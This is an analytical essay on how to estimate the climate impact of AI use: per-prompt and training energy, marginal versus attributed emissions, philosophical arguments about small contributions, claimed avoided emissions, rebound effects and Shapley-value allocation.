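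Many of the higher figures may be overestimates. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a finding that benchmarks overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times, because they miss the savings from serving many users at once. Energy use per request also changes quickly. Google reports that its median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, while agents have made single requests far longer.

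### Sharing out the training

Training a model takes a lot of electricity before anyone can use it. An attributional account divides that electricity by all the prompts the model will ever answer:

training energy per prompt = energy used in training ÷ prompts answered over the model's life

Suppose a company trains a model on 25,000 chips for 100 days, using 1 kW per chip including overheads. Training takes 60 GWh. If the model answers 100 billion prompts before the company retires it, each prompt's share of the training energy is 0.6 Wh, which is more than the answer itself uses. At a trillion prompts, the share falls to 0.06 Wh. Companies keep both the training energy and the number of prompts secret, and there is no agreed way to count failed training runs or a model that later models build on.

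In *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, Andy Masley, a former physics teacher who writes about AI and the environment, uses a shortcut to estimate a prompt's total emissions. He takes 0.3 Wh for an answer and assumes that training uses about 40% of AI's energy, which brings the total to 0.5 Wh. He multiplies this by an emission rate 48% above the American average, on the grounds that data centres use dirtier electricity than other customers, and adds 4% for making the chips. The result is 0.28 grams per prompt.

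The 48% adjustment is doubtful. It implies almost the same rate as Guidi and colleagues found, which is probably too high because they left out clean power plants. Without the adjustment, Masley's method gives 0.19 grams. But his final rate, 0.55 tonnes per megawatt-hour, happens to be close to short-run marginal rates in the United States, so his 0.28 grams is a reasonable estimate of added emissions, even though he was calculating a share of total emissions.

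The 40% is uncertain too. A brief from Bowdoin College, citing MIT Technology Review, says that answering prompts takes 80–90% of AI computing, which leaves 10–20% for training. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* puts training at 32–56% of the total footprint in its worked example, depending on how many tokens the model handles over its life. These ranges measure slightly different things, since one is a share of computing and the other a share of the footprint. If an answer takes 0.3 Wh, they imply a total of 0.33 to 0.68 Wh once training is included.

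The next prompt causes none of this training energy use. The model already exists, and its training emissions stay in the atmosphere whether or not anyone uses it again. But a prompt can affect the next model, because use brings in money and persuades investors to supply more.

A subscription may add more energy use by funding training than the subscriber's prompts do. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month and the company spends a quarter of that on training. Couch's figures imply about 75 Wh per dollar of computing at Anthropic's prices, so the $5 for training would pay for about 375 Wh. Ten prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each use 72 Wh a month. But a company racing its competitors might train the same model without the extra subscriber.

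### The chance of one more server

When someone sends a prompt, the servers are already running. *Where Does the Energy Go?* measured a server that became 3.2 times as efficient when requests rose from 1 to 16 a second, because it could process them together. Sixteen times the requests therefore took five times the energy. The fifteen additional requests each used, on average, 27% as much energy as the first, while the average across all sixteen was 31%. In the same tests, a server running a single agent used 63 times as much energy per token as a fully loaded one. Over a few seconds, then, one more prompt adds somewhat less energy than the average prompt uses on a busy server, and can add far less than the average on a nearly empty one.

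Over months, companies buy more servers as use grows, and they can't buy a millionth of a server. Suppose a server draws 10 kW around the clock, or 240 kWh a day, and can answer a million prompts a day. Its owner adds another whenever daily use has grown by a million prompts. Someone who starts sending one prompt a day will almost certainly change nothing. But nobody knows how close the total is to the next million, so there is a one-in-a-million chance that this prompt is the one that triggers the purchase:

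expected added energy = (1 ÷ 1,000,000) × 240 kWh = 0.24 Wh a day

The average use per prompt is also 240 kWh divided by a million. The size of the server doesn't matter, because one ten times as big would be a tenth as likely to depend on one person's prompt.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan made this argument about meat in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011). If a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25, most customers who give up chicken make no difference, but one in 25 prevents an order for a whole crate. Each customer should therefore expect to spare one chicken on average. *Follow Up on AI Use Environmental Concerns* (2025), from the newsletter Interrupted Thoughts, argues that a few people withdrawing from AI will have no effect on the scale of data-centre investment. They will probably have none, but Kagan's reasoning also counts the small chance that they will have a large one.

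Mark Budolfson objected in *The Inefficacy Objection to Consequentialism* (2019) that real supply chains have buffers and waste, so one customer's chance of changing an order can be much smaller than Kagan's arithmetic suggests. A buffer alone doesn't invalidate the arithmetic for AI, because a company that always keeps 10% of its servers spare still orders more when use grows. But the expected effect differs from the average when something other than use determines how many servers run.

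Scarcity is the most important case at present. Bahi describes electricity supply as the limit on how fast companies can deploy AI, and chips have been scarce as well. If a company already runs every chip it can obtain, an extra agent task of 150 Wh displaces about 440 short chat answers or takes time from a training run. The task adds nothing to total electricity use for now, although an accountant would still attribute 150 Wh to it. Queues and high prices encourage companies to order more chips, so the task may add some electricity use later.

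Timing also matters, because companies size their systems for the busiest hours. A prompt at three in the morning runs on machines they bought to handle the afternoon, so it adds to the energy used but hardly affects how many machines they buy.

The error can also go the other way. Companies order servers years ahead, and if they read this year's growth as a sign of more to come, a thousand new users may lead them to build for two thousand. A general version of the formula is:

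expected added energy = average energy × new capacity built per unit of new demand

The last term is 1 if growth is proportional. Google's median prompt adds 0.07 Wh if scarce chips hold the term to 0.3, and 0.48 Wh if the term is 2. No published study seems to have measured this term. The average is still the best starting point, but it could be two or three times too high or too low.

### Masley's argument

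The Carnegie Endowment podcast *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) introduces Masley as "the most influential debunker of data center myths". His main argument compares the emissions from a prompt with a person's total emissions. The average American causes about 18 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, or 49 kilograms a day. At 0.28 grams per prompt, raising the daily figure by 1% would take about 1,800 prompts a day. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, he concludes that people who want to cut their emissions should look at flights, diet and heating, and that worrying about chatbots distracts from things that matter.

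Hannah Ritchie, head of research at Our World in Data, went through the numbers herself and agreed. Willison (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?*, quotes her conclusion: "I have stopped worrying about it and I think you should too." Couch also quotes her as saying that "asking AI questions every day is still a rounding error" unless one is an "extreme power user".

Masley also limits his claim to chatbots and image generators, not AI as a whole. In an earlier post with the same title, he says of AI video, "I wouldn't use it for the environment". He also warns there of large error bars and accepts that if chatbots were useless, even tiny emissions would be too much. His figure of 30 Wh for "deep research" requests, where a chatbot spends minutes on a long report, is only a guess. He also grants that a new data centre can make fossil-fuel plants run more.

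Hausfather replies that the small numbers are right but describe a shrinking part of how people use AI. His own agents would use about 1.1 MWh over a year. At the average emissions rate for US electricity, that is 370 kilograms of CO2 equivalent, roughly 2% of an average American's footprint and half the emissions of a return flight from San Francisco to New York. The climate writer Bill McKibben also argues in *Fun with numbers* that a chatbot question uses little energy but an agent uses a lot. This doesn't refute Masley or Ritchie, who both treated heavy use separately, but their conclusion doesn't apply to a programmer who runs several agents all day.

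### Do small amounts add up?

Other critics accept that a single prompt has a trivial effect but object that people send so many. *The True Price of Every ChatGPT Prompt*, from the Earth Day campaign, cites the 2.5 billion prompts sent to ChatGPT each day. The website glia.ca makes the point more generally: "per-use triviality does not scale to aggregate innocence".

At 0.28 grams each, 2.5 billion prompts a day emit about 256,000 tonnes a year. That is less than the 280,320 tonnes that the 100 MW data centre in earlier sections adds on a gas-powered grid, and a little over 1% of the lowest estimate of the emissions attributed to AI. If the mean prompt uses nine times the median, as in the example above, the total is 2.3 million tonnes. In either case, most of AI's emissions come from something other than short chats. Agents could change this. Bahi calculates that if a billion people each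 gave agents ten tasks a day, the agents would draw about 63 GW, roughly the average draw of all the world's data centres in 2026.

In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley gives the example of someone who stops the microwave one second early and argues that this would save a huge amount of energy if everyone did it. It would, but everyone could do something more useful instead. Multiplying each option's savings by eight billion people doesn't change which option saves the most. Elsewhere Masley writes that "we should behave in the ways we'd want the group to behave", and he would want the group to cut its largest emissions first.

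He is right about how individuals should set priorities, but his argument doesn't show that total emissions are acceptable. Efficiency rules for microwaves can save a second's worth of energy in every kitchen with almost no effort from anyone, and rules for data centres could similarly save a little energy on every prompt.

Another objection is that prompts help justify construction, or encourage others to use AI by making it seem normal. Masley tests this with a deliberately extreme case in which each user recruits ten friends. Even if the first user is blamed for all ten friends' use, emissions per prompt rise only to about 2.8 grams, and adding 1% still takes more than 170 prompts a day. The friends are also responsible for their own prompts, so adding up everyone's figures would count the same emissions many times.

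On construction, he says that television also depends on a vast infrastructure, and he suspects that the two roughly cancel out in a comparison. This is his weakest answer, because added emissions depend on how much construction the next hour of use causes, and that could be very different for a mature industry and one that is building as fast as it can. The threshold formula handles the objection better because it assigns each prompt only its expected share of new servers.

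### What the philosophers' cases imply

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore an act's effects just because nobody can perceive them. In one example, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the pain of a thousand victims by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, and Parfit concludes that each torturer acts wrongly, because an act can be wrong as part of a set of acts that does harm. A defender of AI therefore can't excuse a prompt merely by saying that no one will notice its effect.

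Parfit's torturers all press the same kind of button, though, whereas emitters' actions differ in how much they add. If some torturers had a dial that did a million times as much as the others' buttons, anyone who wanted to reduce the pain would begin with the dials. Parfit's argument supports counting prompts, and Masley's comparison helps us judge how much weight to give them.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong came to the opposite view in *It's Not My Fault* (2005). He asks whether it is wrong to drive a fuel-hungry car on a sunny Sunday just for fun. He argues that global warming will happen with or without that drive, and he can find no moral principle that shows the drive to be wrong. He thinks the real obligation is to get governments to act. This argument would excuse chatbot use, but it would also excuse the flight to Europe. Masley treats skipping such a flight as a real benefit to the climate,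 so he can't rely on this defence.

John Broome's position fits the evidence on servers and power plants better. In *Climate Matters* (2012) he holds that each person's emissions do harm in expectation, even if nobody can trace the harm to a victim. He roughly estimates that the lifetime emissions of someone in a rich country, about 800 tonnes, take a little over six months of healthy life from other people. At that rate, a prompt that emits 0.28 grams takes about five thousandths of a second, and a year of running Hausfather's agents takes about two hours. Nearly any benefit to the user outweighs the harm from the prompt. A decent person would want a reason for taking two hours of someone else's healthy life, and a year's professional work may well be one.

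### A person, an employer and a default setting

Someone who sends ten ordinary prompts a day adds about one kilogram of CO2 a year. Giving them up does almost nothing for the climate, and some evidence suggests that campaigns for personal restraint can do harm. Stanford's *Why common climate messaging often backfires* describes a study in which people who saw material only about personal behaviour became less willing to vote or demonstrate for climate action. The study wasn't about AI, but it lends some support to Masley's worry about distraction.

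Heavy users of agents or video have more reason to consider their emissions. Hausfather sends simple tasks to smaller models, which he estimates use five to seven times less energy per token, and tries not to run several agents at once for frivolous tasks. He adds that restraint by a small group of heavy users "is not going to bend any curves". Couch compares his daily use to an extra run of the dishwasher. He has kept using agents and donates to clean-power groups.

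Masley, in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, reports meeting people whose employers refused to buy chatbot access because of the emissions per prompt. Suppose 10,000 employees each send 20 short prompts on 230 working days a year. At 0.28 grams per prompt, their emissions would total 13 tonnes a year, less than the average American causes. If 1,000 of them also used agents as heavily as Hausfather does, that would add 370 tonnes a year. The employer would do better to allow the chatbot and look closely at the use of agents.

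An organisation's contract for several million prompts a day is likely to lead to new servers, so its effect doesn't depend on a one-in-a-million chance, as a single user's prompt does. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* advises companies to list every AI service they use, estimate emissions from token counts where they have them, and ask suppliers for energy per token and the region where the servers run. For a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, the estimate is 13.4 tonnes when based on spending, but 3.2 to 4.5 tonnes when based on the supplier's figures.

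The claim that AI use is negligible is weakest when a company switches AI on for everyone. Daily Herald's *As AI becomes part of everyday life* notes that phones, search engines, word processors and email now include AI. Belshaw, a critic of Masley, complains that this almost forces people to use it. Suppose a search engine handles five billion searches a day and adds a 0.3 Wh AI answer to each. The answers would use about 550,000 MWh a year and, at 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, add 219,000 tonnes of emissions. If people would have asked for an AI answer to only one search in five, providing a button instead would have added only 44,000 tonnes. The other 175,000 tonnes result from one decision about a default setting, so the managers who make it can't say that their contribution is too small to matter.

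## Should emissions that AI replaces or helps avoid be subtracted?

Emissions that AI replaces or helps avoid should be subtracted if they would have occurred without AI, but few published figures meet this condition. Comparisons between AI and human workers credit AI with avoiding emissions that the workers go on causing. The large estimates of savings in power, farming and transport describe what could happen by 2035 if companies and governments removed many obstacles. Anyone who subtracts savings also has to add the emissions AI raises elsewhere, for instance by helping oil companies or speeding up economic growth. On present evidence, AI could either raise or lower emissions overall.

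### A page written by a person

The best-known comparison is by Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*. They divided the average American's annual emissions, about 15 tonnes, by the hours in a year to get 1.7 kilograms an hour. At 300 words an hour, a 250-word page takes 50 minutes, so they assigned a human writer about 1.4 kilograms of CO2 equivalent per page. For a writer in India, the figure was about 180 grams. The AI systems emitted 130 to 1,500 times less than humans per page of writing, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration.

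This is attributional accounting applied to a person. The 1.4 kilograms are a share of the emissions from the writer's food, heating, car and everything else, and nearly all of those emissions continue when a chatbot writes the page. Only the computer use could stop. A laptop that draws 30 W uses 25 Wh in 50 minutes, which causes 10 grams of CO2 at 0.4 grams per watt-hour, compared with the 1,400 grams attributed to the writer.

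AI still emits less than the laptop, since a short chat answer adds only about 0.14 grams. But the laptop's 10 grams are avoided only if the writer switches it off. A freelancer who takes on another commission keeps it running, so the AI's emissions are added to the laptop's. One who spends the freed time on a ten-kilometre drive in a petrol car adds about 2 kilograms. Someone also has to write the prompt and check the result, and five minutes of that on the same laptop emits about 1 gram, seven times as much as the answer.

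AI also produces many pages that nobody would have paid a person to write. If a fraction *r* of its pages replaces laptop time, and the laptop is actually used less as a result, each page adds 0.14 − 10*r* grams on average, which falls to zero when *r* is 1.4%. Ordinary chat therefore has to replace very little laptop use to offset its emissions. A coding agent has to replace much more, because a 150 Wh task uses as much electricity as the laptop does in five hours.

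For software, however, estimates suggest that AI emits more than human work does. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier research by the same author, in which language models probably emitted about ten times as much CO2 as manual development on comparable tasks. It also warns that current tools are poor at estimating a query's share of training emissions. Differences in which human emissions are counted can alone explain a disagreement of this size. In Tomlinson's estimate for writing a page, counting only the laptop's emissions instead of the writer's whole footprint lowers the human figure by a factor of 140.

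No study seems to follow the work AI replaces through to actual emissions. The nearest evidence comes from trials of how fast people work. *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, a 2026 IEA report by Spencer and Singh, lists trials in which AI typically cut the time for writing, programming or customer support by 15–50%. The report wrongly lists one result as a 19% reduction, when Becker and colleagues (2025) found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI. Even the trials that found time savings measured speed on a set task, not what people did with the time they saved.

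If a writer loses their job to AI, their emissions may well fall, because people with less money buy less. That reduction would be real, but few defenders of AI would want to cite it as an environmental benefit.

### Savings in other industries

AI can also lower emissions by making other equipment run more efficiently. The IEA's *AI and climate change* estimates that AI could save 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035 in end-use sectors such as buildings, industry and transport if companies widely adopt applications that already exist. In this scenario, called the Widespread Adoption Case, better control of heating and cooling saves around 10% of a building's energy, better routes and driving save vehicles 5–10%, and a better fuel mix improves the energy efficiency of cement production by more than 2%. The total saving would be four times the emissions of all data centres in the IEA's base forecast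 for 2035.

However, the scenario is not a forecast. According to the IEA, there is "currently no momentum that could ensure the widespread adoption" of these applications, and their effect in 2035 "could be marginal". Companies often lack the data, digital equipment or skills. According to the agency's newer summary, policies for open electricity data cover only 10% of the world's consumption. Even if everyone overcame these obstacles, the savings would be "far smaller than what is needed to address climate change", according to the agency, as quoted in Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

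The IEA does not subtract the savings in its main scenarios, because estimates of them extrapolate from individual case studies to whole industries. Its *World Energy Outlook* does include forecasts of data-centre demand, which Spencer and Singh consider the most certain of the estimates that link AI and energy.

In *Green and intelligent*, Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) estimate a much larger saving, 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035, from only three sectors. They rated low-carbon products on price, appeal and availability, judged how AI might improve each rating, and used growth curves from similar technologies to convert the ratings into market shares.

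| Sector | What AI is assumed to change by 2035 | Saving (billion tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Wind and solar plants deliver up to 20% more | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Substitutes reach 18–33%, or 27–50% in a "highly ambitious" case, instead of 8–14% | 0.9–1.6, or 1.7–3.0 |
| Cars | More sharing of vehicles; adoption of electric cars 25–28 percentage points higher | 0.5–0.6 |

Stern and colleagues make the right kind of comparison, between 2035 with these uses of AI and 2035 without them. They estimate the emissions of AI and data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes and conclude that the savings are larger. They probably overestimate those emissions, because their method holds each scenario's emission rates constant until 2035.

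The savings look more doubtful. More than half of the upper total comes from meat and dairy substitutes, whose success depends on AI finding proteins that taste right and, in the most ambitious case, also making every product as cheap as the original. In the power sector, better forecasts mainly help a grid waste less wind and solar power. Ireland wasted about 10% of its wind and solar power in 2025, so ending that waste entirely would raise output by 11%, not 20%. Systemiq, the consultancy where several of the authors work, holds the underlying data, which are not public.

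The estimate also leaves out rebound effects and anything AI does for polluting industries. Stern and colleagues acknowledge this and say they aimed to estimate the size of the potential reduction. A reader who subtracts the full 5.4 billion tonnes from AI's emissions is therefore comparing a best case for avoided emissions with a forecast of AI's own.

### What companies claim

Technology companies have made similar claims for years. Microsoft and the accounting firm PwC estimated that AI could cut world emissions by 1.5–4% by 2030, and Google and the consultancy BCG estimated 5–10%. Stern and colleagues object that neither study was peer reviewed or disclosed its full method, and that companies selling AI produced both.

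Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, traced the 5–10% figure to a 2021 blog post in which BCG extrapolated from its experience with clients. Google was still using the figure in a policy paper for the European Union in April 2025. Joshi's *The AI Climate Hoax* (2026), published by the campaign group Beyond Fossil Fuels, also reviews 154 claims that some use of AI reduces emissions, taken from eight prominent sources, including the IEA's 2025 report, the paper by Stern and colleagues, and publications by Google and Microsoft.

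Only 26% of the claims cited published academic work. Another 29% cited corporate publications, 8% cited media, campaign groups or other institutions, and 36% cited nothing. Some of the IEA's references were also weak. Its source for the claim that AI can prevent up to half of building-material waste is the website of a cost-estimating firm, which offers no evidence. Its source for the claim that a cruise line cut fuel use by 5% is a website that names no human authors.

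These percentages count claims rather than tonnes, so a minor anecdote counts as much as a national programme. Four of the eight sources came from Microsoft. Joshi excluded the modelling by the IEA and by Stern and colleagues, so the count can't show that their totals are wrong. It does show that many of the examples companies use to make large totals believable have little evidence behind them. Joshi also calls the claim of a net climate benefit "utterly implausible", but missing citations can't prove that.

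One of Joshi's examples is a tool whose real benefit is obscured by a false total. In its 2025 environmental report, Google says that the tool, which maps roofs for solar panels, helped its partners reduce emissions by 6 million tonnes in 2024, while emitting 1,000 tonnes itself. According to a footnote, the 6 million tonnes include all the emissions the panels avoided, not just the part that depended on the map. Many of those households would have bought panels anyway. The installer, the manufacturer and the householder could also each claim the same tonnes.

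If the map was decisive for one installation in a hundred, it avoided 60,000 tonnes, which is still 60 times what it emitted. It breaks even if it was decisive for one in 6,000. The tool is therefore very probably good for the climate, even though Google's figure could be a hundred times too high. An error of that size matters when someone subtracts the saving from the company's other emissions. Six million tonnes would be 40% of Alphabet's location-based emissions from electricity in 2025, while 60,000 would be 0.4%.

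### Chatbots and older tools

Generative AI produces text, images or video and includes chatbots such as ChatGPT. Older machine-learning tools do narrower jobs, such as forecasting wind or finding methane leaks in satellite images. Joshi found that 150 of the 154 claims (97%) concerned these older tools. The other four were vague and came from a 2023 Microsoft paper. One was that an AI assistant helps programmers write code up to 55% faster.

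The split between traditional and generative AI is less clear than the 97% figure suggests. Joshi counted a claim as "traditional" when the source gave too little information to classify it, or when it concerned a generative system with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and which Stern and colleagues expect to help with meat substitutes, is neither a chatbot nor a simple forecasting tool.

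Energy use splits between traditional and generative AI very differently than the claims do. Joshi cites scenarios from the equipment maker Schneider Electric in which generative AI uses 6 to 14 times as much electricity as traditional AI in 2030. David Rolnick, who co-founded the organisation Climate Change AI to promote helpful uses of machine learning, is tired of hearing companies use the AI that helps the climate to defend the AI that uses a lot of energy. "We can have the former without the latter", he wrote.

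Past uses of AI partly support his argument. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind reported in 2019, three years before ChatGPT, that machine learning could raise the economic value of wind power by 20%. Uses like this didn't need the present construction boom. Later uses might need it, if general models turn out to be better than specialised ones at designing batteries or proteins. Stern and colleagues include a little of the benefit from such breakthroughs in their estimate, while the IEA leaves breakthroughs out.

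### Oil, gas and rebound

AI can also raise emissions outside its own data centres. The IEA (2025) says in its foreword that AI is already helping energy companies with exploration and production. The agency also lists AI's detection of methane leaks in the same industry as a saving, so a complete account needs to include both the emissions AI adds and those it avoids.

The test for solar panels also applies to extra oil. Burning a barrel emits about 0.43 tonnes of CO2. Suppose AI lets a company pump a million barrels it would otherwise have left in the ground. If no other producer reacts, this adds 430,000 tonnes. But more oil lowers the price a little, and other producers then pump less. If they cut back by 600,000 barrels, the net increase is 400,000 barrels, which adds 172,000 tonnes. A critic who blames AI for all the oil from a field where engineers used it makes the same mistake Google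 made with the panels.

There is little direct evidence on the size of this effect. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, written for the German Informatics Society, include oil and gas among their case studies. But each case draws on only two interviews, and they present the cases as illustrations, not measurements. The study by Will Alpine and colleagues, mentioned earlier, models the effect but doesn't measure it.

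Rebound is the extra consumption that follows when efficiency makes something cheaper. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using in more places. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) apply his argument to AI and warn that efficiency gains alone can't guarantee lower emissions. Drawing on that paper, Schön and colleagues say demand for computing could outpace both efficiency and regulation.

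Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, write this down for AI systems that control the cooling and workload of data centres:

net saving = energy saved at unchanged demand − energy used by the extra demand

The extra demand depends on how far the price of computing falls and how strongly customers respond. Suppose a controller cuts a data centre's electricity use from 100 to 90 GWh a year. Electricity is only part of the cost of computing, so the price falls by 2%. If customers buy 2% more for every 1% off the price, demand grows by 4%, use rises to 93.6 GWh, and the net saving is 6.4 GWh instead of 10. If a more efficient chip cut both energy use and the price by 10%, the same customers would buy 20% more, and use would rise to 108 GWh, more than the original 100.

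Ullah and colleagues coded the abstracts of 63 papers and found that none of the control studies among them included rebound. Some of those studies may discuss it in the full text, but a published saving of 10% almost always assumes that nobody buys more computing.

Recent data are consistent with a strong rebound but don't prove one. The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, according to the IEA, yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Lower cost must explain some of that growth, but AI also became more capable, and people would probably have used it more even at the old price.

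Rebound effects can also offset savings in other sectors. Stern and colleagues expect shared vehicles to save 0.4 billion tonnes, assuming AI leads people to drive less in total. The IEA mentions that driverless cars could instead increase driving by drawing passengers away from buses and trains.

### Energy for a bigger economy

If AI makes workers more productive, people earn more and buy more, and much of what they buy takes energy to make or use. The comparison between human and machine writers is incomplete without this effect, because when people spend the hour that AI saves on more work, they add to economic growth.

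Spencer and Singh estimate this effect from OECD modelling in which AI raises the world's output by 1.3–3.8% in 2035. World energy demand would then be higher by 0.9–2.6%, or 6–19 exajoules (an exajoule is about 278 TWh). Energy demand rises by less than output because much of the growth is in services and in rich countries. In its summary of the same work, the IEA gives a wider range of 1–4% and says that energy policy matters far more than this boost.

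Known uses of AI could save around 14 exajoules, and data centres would use 3.4 to 5.9. If all the savings materialise, adding everything up gives anything from a saving of about 5 exajoules to an increase of about 11. Spencer and Singh advise against such a sum because its parts differ so much in reliability, and the width of the range supports their advice.

Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, attempt this calculation anyway, using a model that links the economy and the climate up to 2100. They model two scenarios. In the first, AI affects growth about as much as earlier information technology did, and income per person grows by 2.1% a year instead of slowing to 1.8%. In the second, AI affects growth like an industrial revolution, and income per person grows by 4.1% a year.

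| Emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes of CO2) | Modest growth | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Added by a larger economy | +12.8 | +21.2 |
| Added by computing | +9.9 | +40.4 |
| Avoided through uses of AI (the remainder) | −8.3 | −12.3 |
| With AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |

Ye and colleagues set the savings at 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between the IEA's and Stern's figures. To cancel the emissions it adds, AI would have to cut the whole economy's emissions by about 28% in the first scenario and 90% in the second.

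The direction of the result is more believable than its size. The model has no separate energy sector and gives each dollar of AI equipment an emission rate that falls over time along an assumed path. It also assumes very weak climate policy, with a carbon price that starts at $6 a tonne. If power grids get clean faster than the model assumes, both additions shrink. With an optimal carbon tax, the climate costs of AI fall from about a fifth of its economic benefits to under 4% in the modest future.

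### Direct, induced and avoided

The full calculation has three parts:

net added emissions = direct added emissions + emissions induced elsewhere − emissions avoided elsewhere

Direct emissions come from the power plants that supply AI and from making its hardware. Induced emissions include those from extra oil, rebound effects and economic growth. As with purchases of clean power, avoided emissions count only if they are additional, meaning that they would have occurred without AI.

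The emissions that AI might add and avoid in 2035 can be roughly compared. The IEA expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes. If emissions rise in proportion to energy demand, AI-driven growth would add 315 to 910 million tonnes, or 0.9–2.6% of the present 35 billion tonnes from burning fuel. Known uses of AI could avoid 1,400 million tonnes if the IEA's adoption scenario came true in full.

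| Share of potential savings achieved | Data centres only (million tonnes) | With low AI-driven growth | With high AI-driven growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1,050 | −735 | −140 |
| Half | −350 | −35 | +560 |
| A quarter | 0 | +315 | +910 |
| None | +350 | +665 | +1,260 |

The 350 million tonnes are attributed emissions from all computing, not just AI, and the table leaves out oil, rebound and hardware. Still, a defender of AI needs a quarter of the potential savings to be achieved if they ignore growth, and between 48% and 90% if they include it. No one has measured how much of these savings companies have achieved so far.

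### Can one use excuse another?

Even a negative total wouldn't justify every use of AI. Suppose a company runs a tool that helps grids forecast wind power. The tool emits 1,000 tonnes a year and avoids 60,000. The company also runs a video generator that emits 20,000 tonnes a year and avoids none. Together they lower emissions by 39,000 tonnes a year, but the forecasting tool alone would lower them by 59,000. The video generator adds 20,000 tonnes regardless of how much the other tool avoids, so the company can't defend it by pointing to the forecasts.

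The two uses are harder to separate when one depends on the other. If the profits from video pay for the forecasts and nobody else would fund them, closing the generator could lose 59,000 tonnes of savings. A defender who argues this needs evidence, and a forecasting tool that emits only 1,000 tonnes a year is cheap enough to run that a grid operator would probably pay for it. A better example is a single model that does both jobs. If training it emits 30,000 tonnes and the company would train it for either purpose alone, only ending both uses avoids those emissions.

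Critics have to accept the same rule. Emissions from oil found with AI count toward the total for AI as a whole, but asking a chatbot for a recipe causes none of that oil to be pumped, unless the question somehow helps pay for the exploration software.

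## Does the environmental objection depend on added emissions?

The claim that AI makes climate change worse depends on added emissions, but some environmental objections don't. An AI company could take an unfair share of a limited carbon budget, or hide what its data centres do, even if total emissions would be the same without the company. Local air pollution and water use are separate harms, though measuring them requires a baseline too.

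### Why only added emissions might count

A tonne of CO2 warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it. If the world's emissions were the same with and without AI, the heatwaves and floods would be the same too, and nobody could identify any climate harm that AI had caused. On this argument, an activity harms the climate only if it raises emissions above what they would otherwise have been. The total emissions attributed to the activity then matter only as evidence of how much it adds.

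*Carbon Offsetting* (2022) quotes a version of this view from John Broome: "If you successfully offset all your emissions, you do no harm by emissions". Broome concludes that such a person also does no injustice by emitting. Someone who emits ten tonnes and prevents ten leaves the air as it would have been if they had done neither. The philosopher Elson argues in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics* that individuals can work only with the increases and decreases they expect to cause. That wording also covers uncertain cases, such as the small chance that one more prompt leads to one more server.

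Critics of technology companies use the same argument. MIT Sloan's *Will AI derail global climate goals?* (2026) discusses a company's claim that its new data centre would run on carbon-free power from an existing nuclear plant. This arrangement left other customers to draw more from the rest of the grid. "The atmosphere does not care about clever accounting", said John Sterman, who directs MIT's System Dynamics Group. He objects that the company's attributed emissions were zero while total emissions rose.

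An attributed total can still be good evidence of added emissions where somebody has measured how the two are related. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, modelled how 682 fossil-fuel units in the PJM region would have responded to extra demand in each hour of 2025. A data centre drawing a constant extra 100 MW would have added 48,250 tonnes in January. The location-based method would have attributed 25,780 tonnes to the data centre and the rest to other customers. Depending on the month, the attributed figure was 47% to 59% too low, so doubling it gives a fair estimate of short-run added emissions in PJM. The model leaves out transmission limits and new power plants, so that multiplier could be badly wrong over twenty years.

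### Why charge the coal plant to AI?

On a hot evening, a coal plant may run harder because total demand is high. It would run less if either data centres or air conditioners used less power, so a defender of AI can fairly ask why anyone should attribute the plant's extra emissions to AI.

Suppose a data centre and a city's new air conditioners each need 1 GW. The grid has 1 GW of clean power to spare, and only a coal plant emitting 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour can supply more. Whichever load arrives first adds no emissions, and the other adds 900 tonnes an hour.

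| Order of arrival | Data centre adds (tonnes an hour) | Air conditioners add (tonnes an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre first | 0 | 900 |
| Air conditioners first | 900 | 0 |
| Average of both orders | 450 | 450 |

The average in the last row is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint result among those who produced it:

user's share = average, over all orders of arrival, of (emissions just after the user joins − emissions just before)

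Feng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning-Accelerated Shapley Value for Fair Allocation in Power Systems*, attribute the Shapley value's reputation for fairness to four conditions that no other method satisfies together. The shares add up to the total. Users with identical effects on emissions get identical shares. A user who never changes emissions gets a share of zero. Finally, a user's share of the combined emissions from two separate hours equals the sum of its shares for each hour.

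Calculating the value exactly requires working out emissions for every possible group of users, and thirty users form more than a billion groups. Feng and colleagues instead trained a neural network to estimate the emissions, which let them cover 1,951 plants and users within five minutes. They divided responsibility for emissions among power plants as well as users. In their simulation of Texas, regions rich in renewables offset part of their responsibility by exporting power, while cities with heavy demand were assigned more.

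The Shapley value also gives attributed emissions a better justification than convenience. In the first worked example, a new 1 GW data centre joins a gas-powered grid with 10 GW of existing demand. If the users are eleven equal blocks of 1 GW, each gets an eleventh of the 2,800 tonnes, or about 255, which is the same as the data centre's attributed figure. In this simple case, a user's attributed emissions are what it would add on average across all the orders in which the users could join the grid.

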